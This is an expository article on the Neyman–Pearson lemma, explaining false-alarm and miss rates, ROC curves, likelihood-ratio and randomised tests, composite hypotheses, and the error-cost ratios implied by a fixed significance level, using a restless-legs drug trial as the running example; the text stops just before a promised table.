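# The Neyman–Pearson lemma and how to set a test's threshold when error costs are unequal or unknown

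## Two kinds of error and one threshold

The Neyman–Pearson lemma is a statistical theorem about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Neyman and Pearson proved it in 1933 in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It applies when someone must decide from noisy evidence whether a signal is present, such as a tumour on a scan or the effect of a drug. They can make two kinds of error, seeing a signal that is absent or missing one that is present. For any fixed rate of the first error, the lemma identifies the test with the lowest rate of the second. It does not determine what the fixed rate should be, which depends on the cost of each error and how often a signal is present.

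### Four outcomes

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes for psychology students, gives the example of a radiologist who examines a CT scan for a tumour and answers yes or no. There are four possible outcomes. A yes is a hit if there is a tumour and a false alarm if there isn't. A no is a miss if there is a tumour and a correct rejection if there isn't.

Two radiologists with the same training can look at the same scan and disagree about whether it shows a tumour, because they differ on how much evidence is enough to say yes. One thinks that early diagnosis may save a life and that a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy, and so leans towards yes. The other worries more about unnecessary surgery and expects the next check-up to catch any real tumour, and so leans towards no.

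Statisticians call "no signal" the null hypothesis and "signal present" the alternative. A false alarm is a type I error, and its rate, α, is the probability of a false alarm when the null is true. A miss is a type II error, and its rate, β, is the probability of a miss when the alternative is true. Power is 1 − β, the probability of detecting a signal that is present. In screening for lung tumours, α is the fraction of healthy lungs that are flagged, and β is the fraction of lungs with tumours that are missed.

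Looking at only one error rate can easily mislead. Heeger describes a study of 10,000 medical cases in Boston, in which a commission judged that doctors had handled 100 very badly. Only 20 of those 100 led to a lawsuit. If negligence is the signal and a lawsuit counts as deciding that the signal is present, the miss rate is 80%, and some commentators concluded that patients sue too rarely. But the figures leave out the other 9,900 cases. If 9,000 of those had also led to lawsuits, it would have been at least as fair to complain that patients sue too often.

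### A drug trial as two curves

To calculate the probabilities of the two errors, we need to know how the data vary under each hypothesis. Muirhead and Şoaita (2012), in *On an Approach to Bayesian Sample Sizing in Clinical Trials*, plan a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome. Clinicians score the severity of the syndrome from 0 to 40, and the trial compares the fall in score on the drug with the fall on a placebo. They assume a standard deviation of 8 points, close to the average in an earlier published trial, and treat a difference of 4 points between the arms as clinically meaningful. Each arm has 64 patients. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, works through the same trial.

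The analyst will see one number that matters, the difference between the two arms' average improvements. Chance alone moves that difference about, with a standard deviation of 8 × √(2/64), or 1.41 points. Dividing the observed difference by 1.41 gives a result x on a standard scale. If the drug does nothing, x follows a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the drug is worth 4 points, x follows a curve of the same shape centred on 4/1.41 = 2.83. The distance between the two centres is the separation d, and in general

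d = (difference to detect / standard deviation) × √(patients per arm / 2).

Suppose the analyst decides that the drug works whenever x is above some cutoff c. Then

α = Φ(−c) and β = Φ(c − d),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, or in other words the chance that a standard normal quantity comes out below z. A false alarm happens when the curve centred on 0 yields a result above c, and by symmetry the area to the right of c equals the area to the left of −c. A miss happens when the curve centred on d yields a result below c, a point that lies c − d from that curve's centre. Spreadsheets compute Φ directly. Printed tables need a little care: NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, from the US standards institute, lists the area between 0 and z. For z = 1.96 that area is 0.475, and subtracting it from 0.5 gives Φ(−1.96)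 = 0.025.

Here are three possible cutoffs for the trial.

| Cutoff c | Observed difference needed (points) | False-alarm rate α | Miss rate β | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | 2.00 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| 1.960 | 2.77 | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| 2.576 | 3.64 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The middle row is the conventional design. Muirhead and Şoaita note that confirmatory trials usually test at a two-sided 5% level, which leaves 2.5% for the direction in which the drug beats placebo, and they aimed for 80% power. The top row puts the cutoff halfway between the two centres, where the error rates are equal.

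These formulas apply only when each hypothesis completely specifies the probabilities of the data. Neyman and Pearson call such a hypothesis simple, and call a hypothesis composite when it leaves some quantity open. If the standard deviation is known, "the drug makes no difference" and "the drug has a benefit of 4 points" are both simple. "The drug helps" is composite because it covers every positive difference, so it has no single miss rate. At the 1.96 cutoff, the analyst would miss a true benefit of 2 points about 71% of the time and one of 6 points about 1% of the time. A power figure therefore means little without the effect size used to calculate it.

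A cutoff on x is natural here because x is a single number and larger values favour the drug. Many data sets, such as the pixels of a CT scan, have no such obvious scale, but the likelihood ratio supplies one. It is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. For a continuous measurement, the heights of the two curves replace the probabilities. In the trial the ratio equals exp(dx − d²/2). An observed difference of exactly 4 points has a ratio of about 55, so that result is about 55 times as probable if the drug is worth 4 points as if it does nothing. The ratio is about 1/55 for an observed difference of zero and 1 for a difference of 2 points, which is halfway between.

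The threshold k is the likelihood ratio above which the decision is "signal". Because the ratio in the trial increases with x, choosing k is equivalent to choosing c. *Neyman-Pearson Detectors* (Nowak, 2011) shows this for normal data in general. For example, the cutoff c = 1.414 corresponds to k = 1.

### Moving the cutoff and improving the data

Each row of the table has fewer false alarms and more misses than the row above it. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off for every possible cutoff, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. For the trial, a cutoff too high for any result to pass gives the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no power. As the cutoff falls, the curve rises steeply through (0.005, 0.600) and (0.025, 0.807), then bends to the right through (0.079, 0.921). It reaches (0.5, 0.998) at c =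 0 and runs almost flat from there to the top right corner, where the analyst approves every drug. An analyst who ignored the data and tossed a coin, fair or biased, would land on the diagonal between the two corners, because the chance of saying "signal" would be the same whether or not the drug worked.

Because the curve bends, each further point of false alarms removed loses more power. Going from the first row of the table to the second removes 5.4 percentage points of false alarms and loses 11.4 points of power, or about two points of power for each point of false alarms. Going from the second row to the third removes only 2 more points of false alarms and loses almost 21 points of power, or about ten for each point. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) finds the same non-linear pattern in plots of β against α for several effect sizes. Machete drew the plots to examine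 proposals that scientists lower their usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005, and objects that the proposers did not work out how many real effects the stricter level would miss.

A test can always make one type of error as rare as one likes. Neyman and Pearson point out that controlling false alarms is very easy, since it only requires shrinking the set of results that count as a signal. Shrinking that set, however, leads to more misses.

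Two people with equal skill can also look unequal because they sit at different points on the same curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a memory test that mixes 25 faces participants have studied with 25 new ones. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. The first answers 84% of the test correctly and the second 74%. Under equal-width normal curves, however, both have a separation of 2.0, so their memories are equally good and the second participant needs less evidence before saying "old".

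Reducing both errors together requires a larger separation, which comes from a stronger signal or less noise. With 128 patients per arm instead of 64, the trial's separation rises from 2.83 to 4. If the analyst keeps the cutoff at an observed difference of 2 points, false alarms and misses both fall from 7.9% to 2.3%. The ROC curve bows further towards the top left corner, where power is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with a separation of 5, in which a cutoff at the midpoint keeps each error to about 0.6%. But separation grows only with the square root of the number of patients, so doubling the separation takes four times as many patients.

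The separation can also turn out smaller than planned. Muirhead and Şoaita warn that planners sometimes underestimate how much patients vary. If the true standard deviation in this trial were 10 points, the separation would be 2.26, and the power at a 2.5% false-alarm rate would be about 62% instead of the planned 80%.

### Weighing the errors

Once the data are fixed, somebody has to pick a point on the curve. Two further quantities bear on the choice. The base rate π is the probability, before the data, that a signal is present. The cost ratio ω is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Together with the error rates they give the expected cost of a test, which is the sum, over both errors, of an error's cost times its overall probability. If a miss costs 1 unit,

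expected cost = ω(1 − π)α + πβ.

The factors 1 − π and π appear because a false alarm can happen only when there is no signal, and a miss only when there is one. Grieve uses an illustrative cost ratio of 3 for the restless-legs trial. The next table applies that ratio and its reverse to the three cutoffs.

| Base rate π | Cost ratio ω | Expected cost at c = 1.414 | At c = 1.960 | At c = 2.576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
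| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.157 | 0.134 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.220 | 0.087 | 0.054 |

A different cutoff does best in each row, although the trial and its data are the same in all three. When a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and half of such drugs work, the lenient cutoff does best. When a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the conventional 1.96 does best. If false alarms are still three times as bad but only one such drug in ten works, the strict cutoff does best by a wide margin, because most trials then test useless drugs and could produce a false alarm.

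Some tests, though, are poor choices whatever the costs. Suppose an analyst discarded half the patients in each arm after the trial. The separation would be 2, and at a false-alarm rate of 2.5% the power would be 52%, against 81% with all the patients. In Dudley's terms, the full test dominates the test on half the patients, which means that its false-alarm rate is no higher, its power is no lower, and at least one of the two is strictly better. A dominated test never has the lower expected cost, whatever the base rate or cost ratio. Neither of two cutoffs on the full data dominates the other, because the stricter one always has fewer false alarms and more misses.

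Anyone setting a threshold has to answer two questions. The first is which tests are worth considering, meaning that no other test on the same data beats them. The second is which of those tests to use, given the costs of the errors and how often a signal is present.

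## Building the best test for a fixed false-alarm rate

For two simple hypotheses, the only tests worth considering compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved this when statisticians had no general method for finding good tests. Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, describes nineteenth-century testing as sporadic and based on statistics chosen by intuition. Neyman and Pearson remarked that "a happy intuition" still seemed to account for many of the criteria in use.

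### A rule of behaviour

Neyman and Pearson began with a disagreement between the French mathematicians Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. Bertrand had asked whether a group of stars that appear close together in the sky form a system or are close only by chance. The usual method was to calculate the probability that chance would produce such a grouping, and to reject chance as the explanation if that probability was very small. Bertrand thought no test of this kind could be reliable, but Borel thought one could be, provided the statistician chose a suitably remarkable feature of the data.

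Neyman and Pearson suspected that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. If a test is supposed to reveal whether these particular stars form a system, they agreed with Bertrand. The angle between two stars can take any value in a continuous range, so every exact value has a probability of zero, and a small probability alone is no evidence of a cause other than chance. But a test can also be what they called a "rule of behaviour", in which a person calculates a quantity x from the data, rejects the hypothesis if x is above a cutoff, and accepts it otherwise. The rule gives no assurance about any single case, but someone who follows it over many cases can know that they will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and may also know that they will reject false ones often enough. In that sense, they agreed with Borel that efficient tests are possible.

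Neyman and Pearson call the set of results that lead to rejection the critical region. They treat two regions with the same false-alarm rate as equally good at avoiding false alarms, because only the frequency of these errors matters, not which samples produce them. Among regions with the same false-alarm rate, the best critical region is the one with the lowest miss rate. Neyman later recalled that the pair took about five years to put the problem in this form, and that the idea came one evening in Warsaw.

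### The lemma and its proof

Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of a result (or its probability densities, if results are continuous) under the null and the alternative. For a set of results w, let P₀(w) and P₁(w) be the total probability of w under the null and the alternative. A test that decides "signal" whenever the result falls in w has a false-alarm rate of P₀(w) and a power of P₁(w).

In a likelihood-ratio test with threshold k, the analyst decides "signal" if p₁ > kp₀, "no signal" if p₁ < kp₀, and "signal" with some probability η if p₁ = kp₀. Writing the rule with a product instead of a ratio avoids dividing by zero for results that cannot happen under the null. Those results always count as a signal and add nothing to the false-alarm rate.

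The modern lemma has three parts, which *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) sets out in general form:

1. For every α between 0 and 1, there is a likelihood-ratio test with a false-alarm rate of exactly α.
2. No test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more power than that test.
3. Any other test with the same false-alarm rate and the same power makes the same decisions, except possibly at ties (p₁ = kp₀) and on results with zero probability under both hypotheses.

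Let R be the likelihood-ratio region, where p₁ > kp₀, and let S be any other region with the same false-alarm rate. Neyman and Pearson proved the second part by removing the overlap between R and S and comparing what remains.

1. Results that lie in both R and S lead to the same decision under either test, so set them aside. This leaves A, the results in R only, and B, the results in S only.
2. R and S have the same probability under the null, and both have lost the same overlap, so P₀(A) = P₀(B).
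3. Every result in A has p₁ > kp₀, so P₁(A) ≥ kP₀(A). Every result in B has p₁ ≤ kp₀, so P₁(B) ≤ kP₀(B).
4. Therefore P₁(A) ≥ kP₀(A) = kP₀(B) ≥ P₁(B). Putting the overlap back, R has at least as much power as S.

If the rival has a lower false-alarm rate than R, then P₀(B) is smaller than P₀(A) and the conclusion still holds.

In the restless-legs trial, R is the set of results with x above 1.96, and its false-alarm rate is 2.5%. Suppose the rival is a two-tailed test with the same false-alarm rate, which decides "signal" when x is above 2.24 or below −2.24. Both tests include everything above 2.24, so they differ only in A, the range from 1.96 to 2.24, and B, everything below −2.24. If the drug does nothing, A and B each have a probability of 1.25%. If the drug's effect is 4 points, A has a probability of 8.6% and B a probability of about 0.00002%. The two-tailed test therefore has a power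 of 72.1%, against 80.7% for R.

A shorter version of the proof also covers tests that randomise. Brown (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, writes each test as a function that gives the probability of deciding "signal" for each result. Let φ* be the likelihood-ratio test and φ any rival. The product (φ* − φ)(p₁ − kp₀) is never negative, because φ* is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Adding the product up over all results gives

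power of φ* − power of φ ≥ k × (α − false-alarm rate of φ),

and the right-hand side cannot be negative if the rival keeps to the limit α. The third part of the lemma follows too. If the rival matches both the power and the false-alarm rate, the products add up to zero, so each must be zero, and the tests can differ only where p₁ = kp₀.

A wide range of results can have the same likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson discuss measurements that are equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval. Suppose the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5 under the null and from 0.1 to 1.1 under the alternative. Results above 0.5 are impossible under the null, so counting them as a signal gives 60% power with no false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. An analyst willing to accept a 5% false-alarm rate can add any part of that range with a total width of 0.05, and every choice gives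 65% power.

Neyman and Pearson found the form of the best region by a different route. Maximising P₁(w) while holding P₀(w) at α is a constrained problem. They turned it into an unconstrained one, in which they chose w to minimise

P₀(w) − kP₁(w)

and afterwards set k so that P₀(w) came out at α. The multiplier k acts as a price that converts one error into the other. They then used the calculus of variations, which here means asking how the expression changes when the region's boundary moves slightly, and found that p₀ = kp₁ all along the boundary of the best region. One can also reach this by considering results one at a time. The expression is the sum of p₀ − kp₁ over the results in w, so including a result lowers the total if p₀ < kp₁ and raises it if p₀ > kp₁. The best region therefore consists of the results with p₀ < kp₁, with ties making no difference.

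In their 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson multiply p₁ by a constant k, whereas a threshold on the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ multiplies p₀. Their k is therefore the reciprocal of the threshold, so a likelihood-ratio threshold of 4.68 corresponds to a k of about 0.21.

### From a false-alarm rate to a cutoff

In practice an analyst builds the test in four steps, shown here for the trial with α = 0.025.

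1. Form the likelihood ratio and simplify it. The trial has a separation d of 2.83, so the ratio is exp(2.83x − 4). Because it rises with x, a cutoff on x is enough.
2. Find how the ratio, or the simpler quantity, varies under the null. Here x follows the standard normal curve.
3. Set the cutoff that results exceed with probability α under the null. That cutoff is 1.96. The corresponding threshold is k = exp(2.83 × 1.96 − 4) = 4.68.
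4. Calculate the power from the distribution under the alternative. It is 1 − Φ(1.96 − 2.83) = 0.807, so β is 0.193.

No other rule based on x with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% or less has a miss rate below 19.3%. If the likelihood ratio's distribution under the null has no convenient formula, the analyst can simulate many data sets under the null, compute the ratio for each, and set the threshold at the value that a fraction α of the ratios exceed.

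### Randomising to reach the exact rate

For any false-alarm rate α, some cutoff on a continuous measurement such as x gives exactly that rate, but when a measurement takes only a few values, moving the cutoff changes the rate in jumps. *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) gives an example with three possible results.

| Result | Probability under the null | Probability under the alternative | Likelihood ratio |
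|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Deciding "signal" only on c gives a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a power of 0.5. Adding b raises them to 0.5 and 0.8. To reach a rate of 0.35, the analyst always decides "signal" on c, never on a, and on b with probability

η = (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.5.

When the result is b, the analyst tosses a fair coin to decide. The power is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. At the conventional false-alarm rate of 0.05, the threshold would be 2.5 and the analyst would decide "signal" on only a quarter of the c results, for a power of 0.125. Without randomising, the analyst could keep to 0.05 only by never deciding "signal".

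The lemma also needs randomising to hold in full. Koning (2024), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, points out that without it the most powerful test need not be a likelihood-ratio test. Suppose a result u has probability 0.02 under the null and 0.20 under the alternative, a result v has probabilities 0.05 and 0.40, and every other result has a likelihood ratio below 1. The ratios of u and v are 10 and 8. If the false-alarm rate is limited to 0.05, a threshold test without randomising can reject the null only on u, because adding v would bring the rate to 0.07. Its power is 0.20. Rejecting only on v uses the whole 0.05 and gives a power of 0.40, even though u is stronger evidence against the null. The randomised test, which always rejects on u and rejects on v 60% of the time, has a higher power than both, at 0.44.

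Analysts rarely use randomised tests. Koning attributes this to an aversion to randomisation, which makes results harder to replicate and lets a coin toss affect the conclusion. He adds that analysts have little to gain from these tests, since most powerful tests need randomisation only for discrete data, and even then ties are often rare. Analysts can instead choose a false-alarm rate that is achievable without randomisation, such as 0.2 or 0.5 in Tabri's example, and report that rate.

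### A statistic that looks right and loses power

Neyman and Pearson give an example in which the best statistic differs from the obvious one. A sample of n measurements comes from a normal distribution with a known mean. The null is that the standard deviation equals some value σ₀, and the alternative is that it is larger. The likelihood ratio depends on the data through the average squared deviation from the known mean, so the best test uses that instead of the sample variance, which averages squared deviations from the sample's own mean. Neyman and Pearson comment that a little reflection might have suggested this, but that people had probably often used the sample variance anyway.

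They compare the best test, which uses the known mean, with the test based on the sample variance, for five measurements and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the null, the sum of squared deviations about the known mean, in units of σ₀², follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, so its cutoff is 15.09. The sum about the sample mean follows one with four degrees of freedom, so its cutoff is 13.28. If the true standard deviation is twice σ₀, both sums are four times as large on average, and each test's miss rate is the probability that its chi-squared variable falls below a quarter of its cutoff. The best test misses 42% of the time and the other test 49%. If the true standard deviation is three times σ₀, the miss rates are 11% and 17%.

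The sample variance does worse because it uses one degree of freedom to estimate a mean that the analyst already knows. A test based on it requires six measurements to match the best test with five.

### Alternatives of unknown size

The lemma compares one null with one alternative, but "the drug helps" is composite, meaning it includes many possible benefits. Sometimes the same test is best against every alternative, and statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. In the trial, the likelihood ratio rises with x for any positive benefit, and the cutoff of 1.96 comes from the null alone, so the same region is best against a benefit of 2, 4 or 6 points. The variance test is another example, because it is best against every standard deviation above σ₀. Neyman and Pearson note that in these cases even knowing exactly how probable each alternative is would not lead to a better test.

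The threshold k changes with the size of the benefit, even though the cutoff stays at 1.96. It is 5.88 for a benefit of 2 points, 4.68 for 4 points and 0.50 for 6 points. In the last case, the analyst will sometimes decide "signal" on a result that is almost twice as probable under the null as under the alternative.

By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, a uniformly most powerful test exists when a single quantity summarises the data and the likelihood ratio rises with that quantity for every alternative on one side of the null. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Detector for QTMS Radar and Noise Radar* (2020) shows why engineers need to check these conditions. In that radar problem, a parameter is zero if there is no target and has an unknown positive value if there is one. Because the alternative is composite, a designer cannot cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma to claim that a likelihood-ratio detector is optimal,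 and the Karlin–Rubin theorem helps only if a single number summarises the data.

Two-sided problems usually have no uniformly most powerful test. Suppose the trial's analyst wants to detect any effect, helpful or harmful, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A one-tailed test for benefit, with a cutoff of 1.645, detects a 4-point benefit 88% of the time and a 4-point harm almost never. A one-tailed test for harm does the reverse. The usual two-tailed test, with cutoffs at 1.96 and −1.96, detects either effect 81% of the time. Each one-tailed test is the best against effects in its direction, so no single test can be best against both.

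One response is to consider only unbiased tests, for which the probability of deciding "signal" is at least as high under every alternative as under the null. The test for benefit is biased, because a "signal" decision is less likely for a harmful drug than for a useless one. Among unbiased tests for a normal mean, the symmetric two-tailed test is uniformly most powerful. However, a best unbiased test does not always exist. *On the Existence of Unbiased Hypothesis Tests* (2025) gives an example with three possible results in which there is a best unbiased test at a false-alarm rate of 1/3 but none at any higher rate.

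The other response is to decide how much each alternative matters. If the analyst gives equal weight to a 4-point benefit and a 4-point harm and maximises the average power, the lemma applies again, with the average of the two likelihoods in place of p₁. The averaged ratio is

½[exp(2.83x − 4) + exp(−2.83x − 4)],

which depends only on how far x is from zero. The result is the ordinary two-tailed test. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, extend this to cases where the benefit of power is not proportional to power. Their motivation is that people who use detection systems tend to misperceive probabilities. They prove that the best rule still compares an averaged likelihood with a multiple of the null likelihood. The complication is that the weights in the average depend on the power of the best rule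 itself, so the analyst usually has to search for it numerically.

In one example, the measurement is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is zero under the null hypothesis and ranges from −1 to 1 under the alternatives. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 10%. If negative and positive means count equally, the analyst decides "signal" when the measurement is below −1.64 or above 1.64. If negative means count three times as much, the cutoffs move to −1.34 and 2.32, and about nine-tenths of the false alarms fall on the negative side.

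Another of their examples combines weighting with randomisation. An analyst tosses a coin ten times to test whether it is fair, with a false-alarm limit of 9% and alternatives in which the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the best rule is to always call the coin biased at 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, and to do so with 78% probability at 2 or 8 heads. If a bias towards tails counts 1.2 times as much as a bias towards heads, the probability rises to 100% at 2 heads and falls to 56% at 8.

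Neyman and Pearson were reluctant to build a weighting of the alternatives into a test. They accepted that an analyst who knew the exact prior probabilities could in theory find the region with the lowest average miss rate. But they thought the grounds for favouring some alternatives were usually vague, and preferred to consider them in the final judgement.

### Nulls that leave something open

When the null hypothesis is composite, a test's false-alarm rate can differ from one version of the null to another. Neyman and Pearson allowed only rejection regions whose false-alarm rate is exactly α under every version. Student's test of a mean meets this condition because its false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the unknown standard deviation.

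Song and colleagues consider two looser requirements. If only the average false-alarm rate must stay within α, the analyst averages the null likelihoods and proceeds as before. If the worst case must stay within α, the best rule averages them over a least favourable distribution, which puts its weight on the versions of the null that are hardest to guard against. For example, if the null covers means from −0.2 to 0.2 and α is 10%, equal weight on both sides gives cutoffs of −1.68 and 1.68. These are slightly wider than for a null of exactly zero, and the false-alarm rate reaches 10% at both ends of the null. If negative means count ten times as much, the cutoffs become −1.51 and 2.44, and the rate is 10% at a mean of −0.2 but 5.65% at 0.2.

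Results like these usually rest on technical conditions, which Koning removes for a composite null against a single alternative. He proves that for any such null and any α, a most powerful test exists and has a likelihood-ratio form. The null likelihood in the ratio comes from an enlarged version of the null, which can include mixtures of the original null's members. The test can still be hard to find, because the analyst has to work out which member of the enlarged null to use, and that depends on the alternative.

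Koning's proof draws on Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*. They work with e-values, which are nonnegative statistics that are chosen before seeing the data and average at most 1 under the null. For any composite null and any single alternative, they prove that an e-value called the numeraire exists. It serves as a generalised likelihood ratio. If the alternative is true, the ratio of any other e-value to the numeraire is at most 1 on average.

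When both hypotheses are composite, there may be no useful test, meaning one whose lowest power under the alternative is above its highest false-alarm rate under the null. This is a minimal demand, since tossing a coin and ignoring the data makes the two rates equal. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, show that a useful test exists exactly when the mixtures of null distributions, together with their limits, are a positive distance from the mixtures of alternative distributions and their limits. Mixtures matter because any upper bound on a test's error rate that holds for every distribution in a hypothesis also holds for every mixture of them. Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The lowest achievable sum of the two worst-case error rates is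 1 minus the distance between the two sets. Lucien Le Cam had shown this by 1955 for hypotheses that satisfy a technical condition, which the 2026 theorem does not need.

In one of their examples, a device shows a number between 0 and 1. Under the null it always shows the same number, but nobody knows which. Under the alternative it draws a new number at random each time. Any number is possible under both hypotheses, so no rule based on a single reading has worst-case power above its worst-case false-alarm rate. Two readings are enough to tell the hypotheses apart, because they match under the null and differ under the alternative.

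In another example, the measurement lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst knows only that its average is at most 0.3 under the null and at least 0.6 under the alternative. The analyst can minimise the sum of the worst-case error rates by deciding "signal" with a probability equal to the measurement. The false-alarm rate is then at most 0.3 and the miss rate at most 0.4, so the minimum sum is 0.7. This rule randomises at every measurement strictly between 0 and 1, not just at a tie to fine-tune the false-alarm rate.

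### The top edge of the ROC curve

By the lemma, no test of two simple hypotheses lies above the curve of likelihood-ratio tests on the ROC plot. In Tabri's example with three results, this curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) to (1, 1). Only the tests between these points need randomisation. The slopes of the three lines are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, which are the likelihood ratios of c, b and a. The slope never increases from left to right, because a likelihood-ratio test rejects the null hypothesis for the results with the highest ratios first.

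Tabri's proof also gives the lowest possible sum of a test's false-alarm rate and miss rate. This limit is found by taking the smaller of each result's two probabilities and adding these up. In the example it is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. The randomised test with a false-alarm rate of 0.35 reaches this limit, since its miss rate is also 0.35.

The guarantee depends on the two probability distributions being correct. Suppose the restless-legs trial's analyst assumes a standard deviation of 8 points when the true figure is 10, and keeps the cutoff at an observed difference of 2.77 points. The false-alarm rate is then 5.8% instead of 2.5%. The test is still on the top edge of the true ROC curve, because larger values of x still favour the drug, but not at the point the analyst intended. A more serious mistake about the shape of the distributions could put the results in the wrong order, and the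 test would fall below the edge. People who estimate the distributions from data, as builders of classifiers do, can expect only to get close to the edge.

The lemma also assumes that the analyst fixes α and the amount of data in advance. An analyst who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the test statistic exceeds 1.96 has a false-alarm rate higher than 2.5%, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the cutoff.

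## Finding the error costs that a fixed rate implies

The lemma ranks tests that share a false-alarm rate α, but not tests with different rates. In the restless-legs trial, choosing between α = 0.025 and α = 0.079 means deciding whether an extra 11.4 percentage points of power are worth a 5.4-point increase in the false-alarm rate. Anyone who picks an α makes this kind of trade-off, even if they are only following a convention, and the trade-off can be calculated with a little algebra.

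### Laplace's judges

Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics could show only how to control and minimise the risks of the two errors, and that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. That depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and what people currently think about the ethics of punishment.

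Suppose there are five judges who vote independently, and each is right 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent prisoners convicted | Guilty prisoners acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Each row is the most powerful test at its own false-alarm rate, so the lemma gives no reason to prefer one row to another. But a court's choice of row reveals something about its priorities. Three votes for guilt out of five are 4 times as probable if the prisoner is guilty as if they are innocent, and four votes are 64 times as probable. A court that requires four votes acquits at a likelihood ratio of 4 and convicts at 64, so its threshold k is between 4 and 64.

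Researchers often skip this choice by using the same α for everything. The statistician Stephen Senn, quoted in *How to test hypotheses if you must* (Grieve, 2015), remarked that the lemma does not show that it is reasonable to fix the type I error rate at the same predetermined level every time and then minimise the type II error rate.

### The slope at the cutoff

With continuous data, each α implies a single value of k. Suppose the trial's analyst lowers the cutoff c by a small amount. The false-alarm rate rises in proportion to the height of the null curve at c, and power rises in proportion to the height of the alternative curve at c. The gain in power for each extra point of false alarms is therefore the ratio of the two heights, which is the likelihood ratio at c. So k is also the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point. Setting x = c in the trial's likelihood ratio, exp(dx − d²/2),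 and taking logarithms gives

ln k = cd − d²/2.

The trial's k is about 4.7, so raising α from 2.5% to 2.6% would add almost half a percentage point of power. An analyst who stops at 2.5% judges that gain too small to justify the extra false alarms, but accepts the slightly larger gain per point of α just below 2.5%. Both judgments are consistent only if the analyst considers about 4.7 points of power just enough to offset one more point of false alarms.

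Turning this exchange rate into a cost ratio requires the base rate π. Expected cost is lowest where the last false alarms accepted cost exactly as much as the misses they prevent, which happens when k = ω(1 − π)/π. The implied cost ratio is therefore

ω = kπ/(1 − π).

If half of such drugs work, ω equals k, and the trial's design implies that a false alarm is 4.7 times as bad as a miss. If only one in ten works, the same design implies a cost ratio of 0.52, so a miss is almost twice as bad as a false alarm. Two people can therefore agree on α = 0.025 but disagree about which error is worse, provided they also disagree about how often such drugs work.

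Grieve derives a version of the formula that needs only the planned error rates, not the effect size or the number of patients. In this version, k is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off a tail area of β, divided by its height at the point that cuts off a tail area of α. For a one-sided α of 0.025 and 90% power, which Grieve calls typical of late-stage drug trials, k is just over 3. The table applies the formula to other designs.

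| Planned power | k at α = 0.05 | k at α = 0.025 | k at α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 4.8 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

A sponsor who enlarges a trial to raise power from 80% to 95% also lowers the implied cost ratio from 4.8 to 1.8, although the sponsor may have meant only to reduce the risk of failure. The table assumes a known standard deviation. Grieve finds that k is somewhat higher when the analyst estimates the standard deviation, and that the difference disappears in large samples.

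Being wrong about the ratio does not always matter much. Pavon (2018), in *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems*, compares the cost of fixing α at 0.05 with the lowest cost achievable, for a test with a separation of 2. Pavon leaves out base rates, which amounts to assuming they are equal. The fixed rate implies a k of 3.6. It costs only about 1% more than the best test if false alarms are really 2.7 times as costly as misses, about 9% more if they are 7.4 times as costly, about 30% more if the two errors cost the same, and 67% more if false alarms are 20 times as costly. An analyst who knows the cost ratio to within a factor of two or so can therefore get close to the best threshold.

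### One rate at several sample sizes

The larger problem with a fixed α is that k changes with the amount of data. In the next table, the number of patients in the restless-legs trial increases while the alternative stays at a benefit of 4 points. The last two columns show the error rates if the analyst keeps k at 4.7 instead of fixing α.

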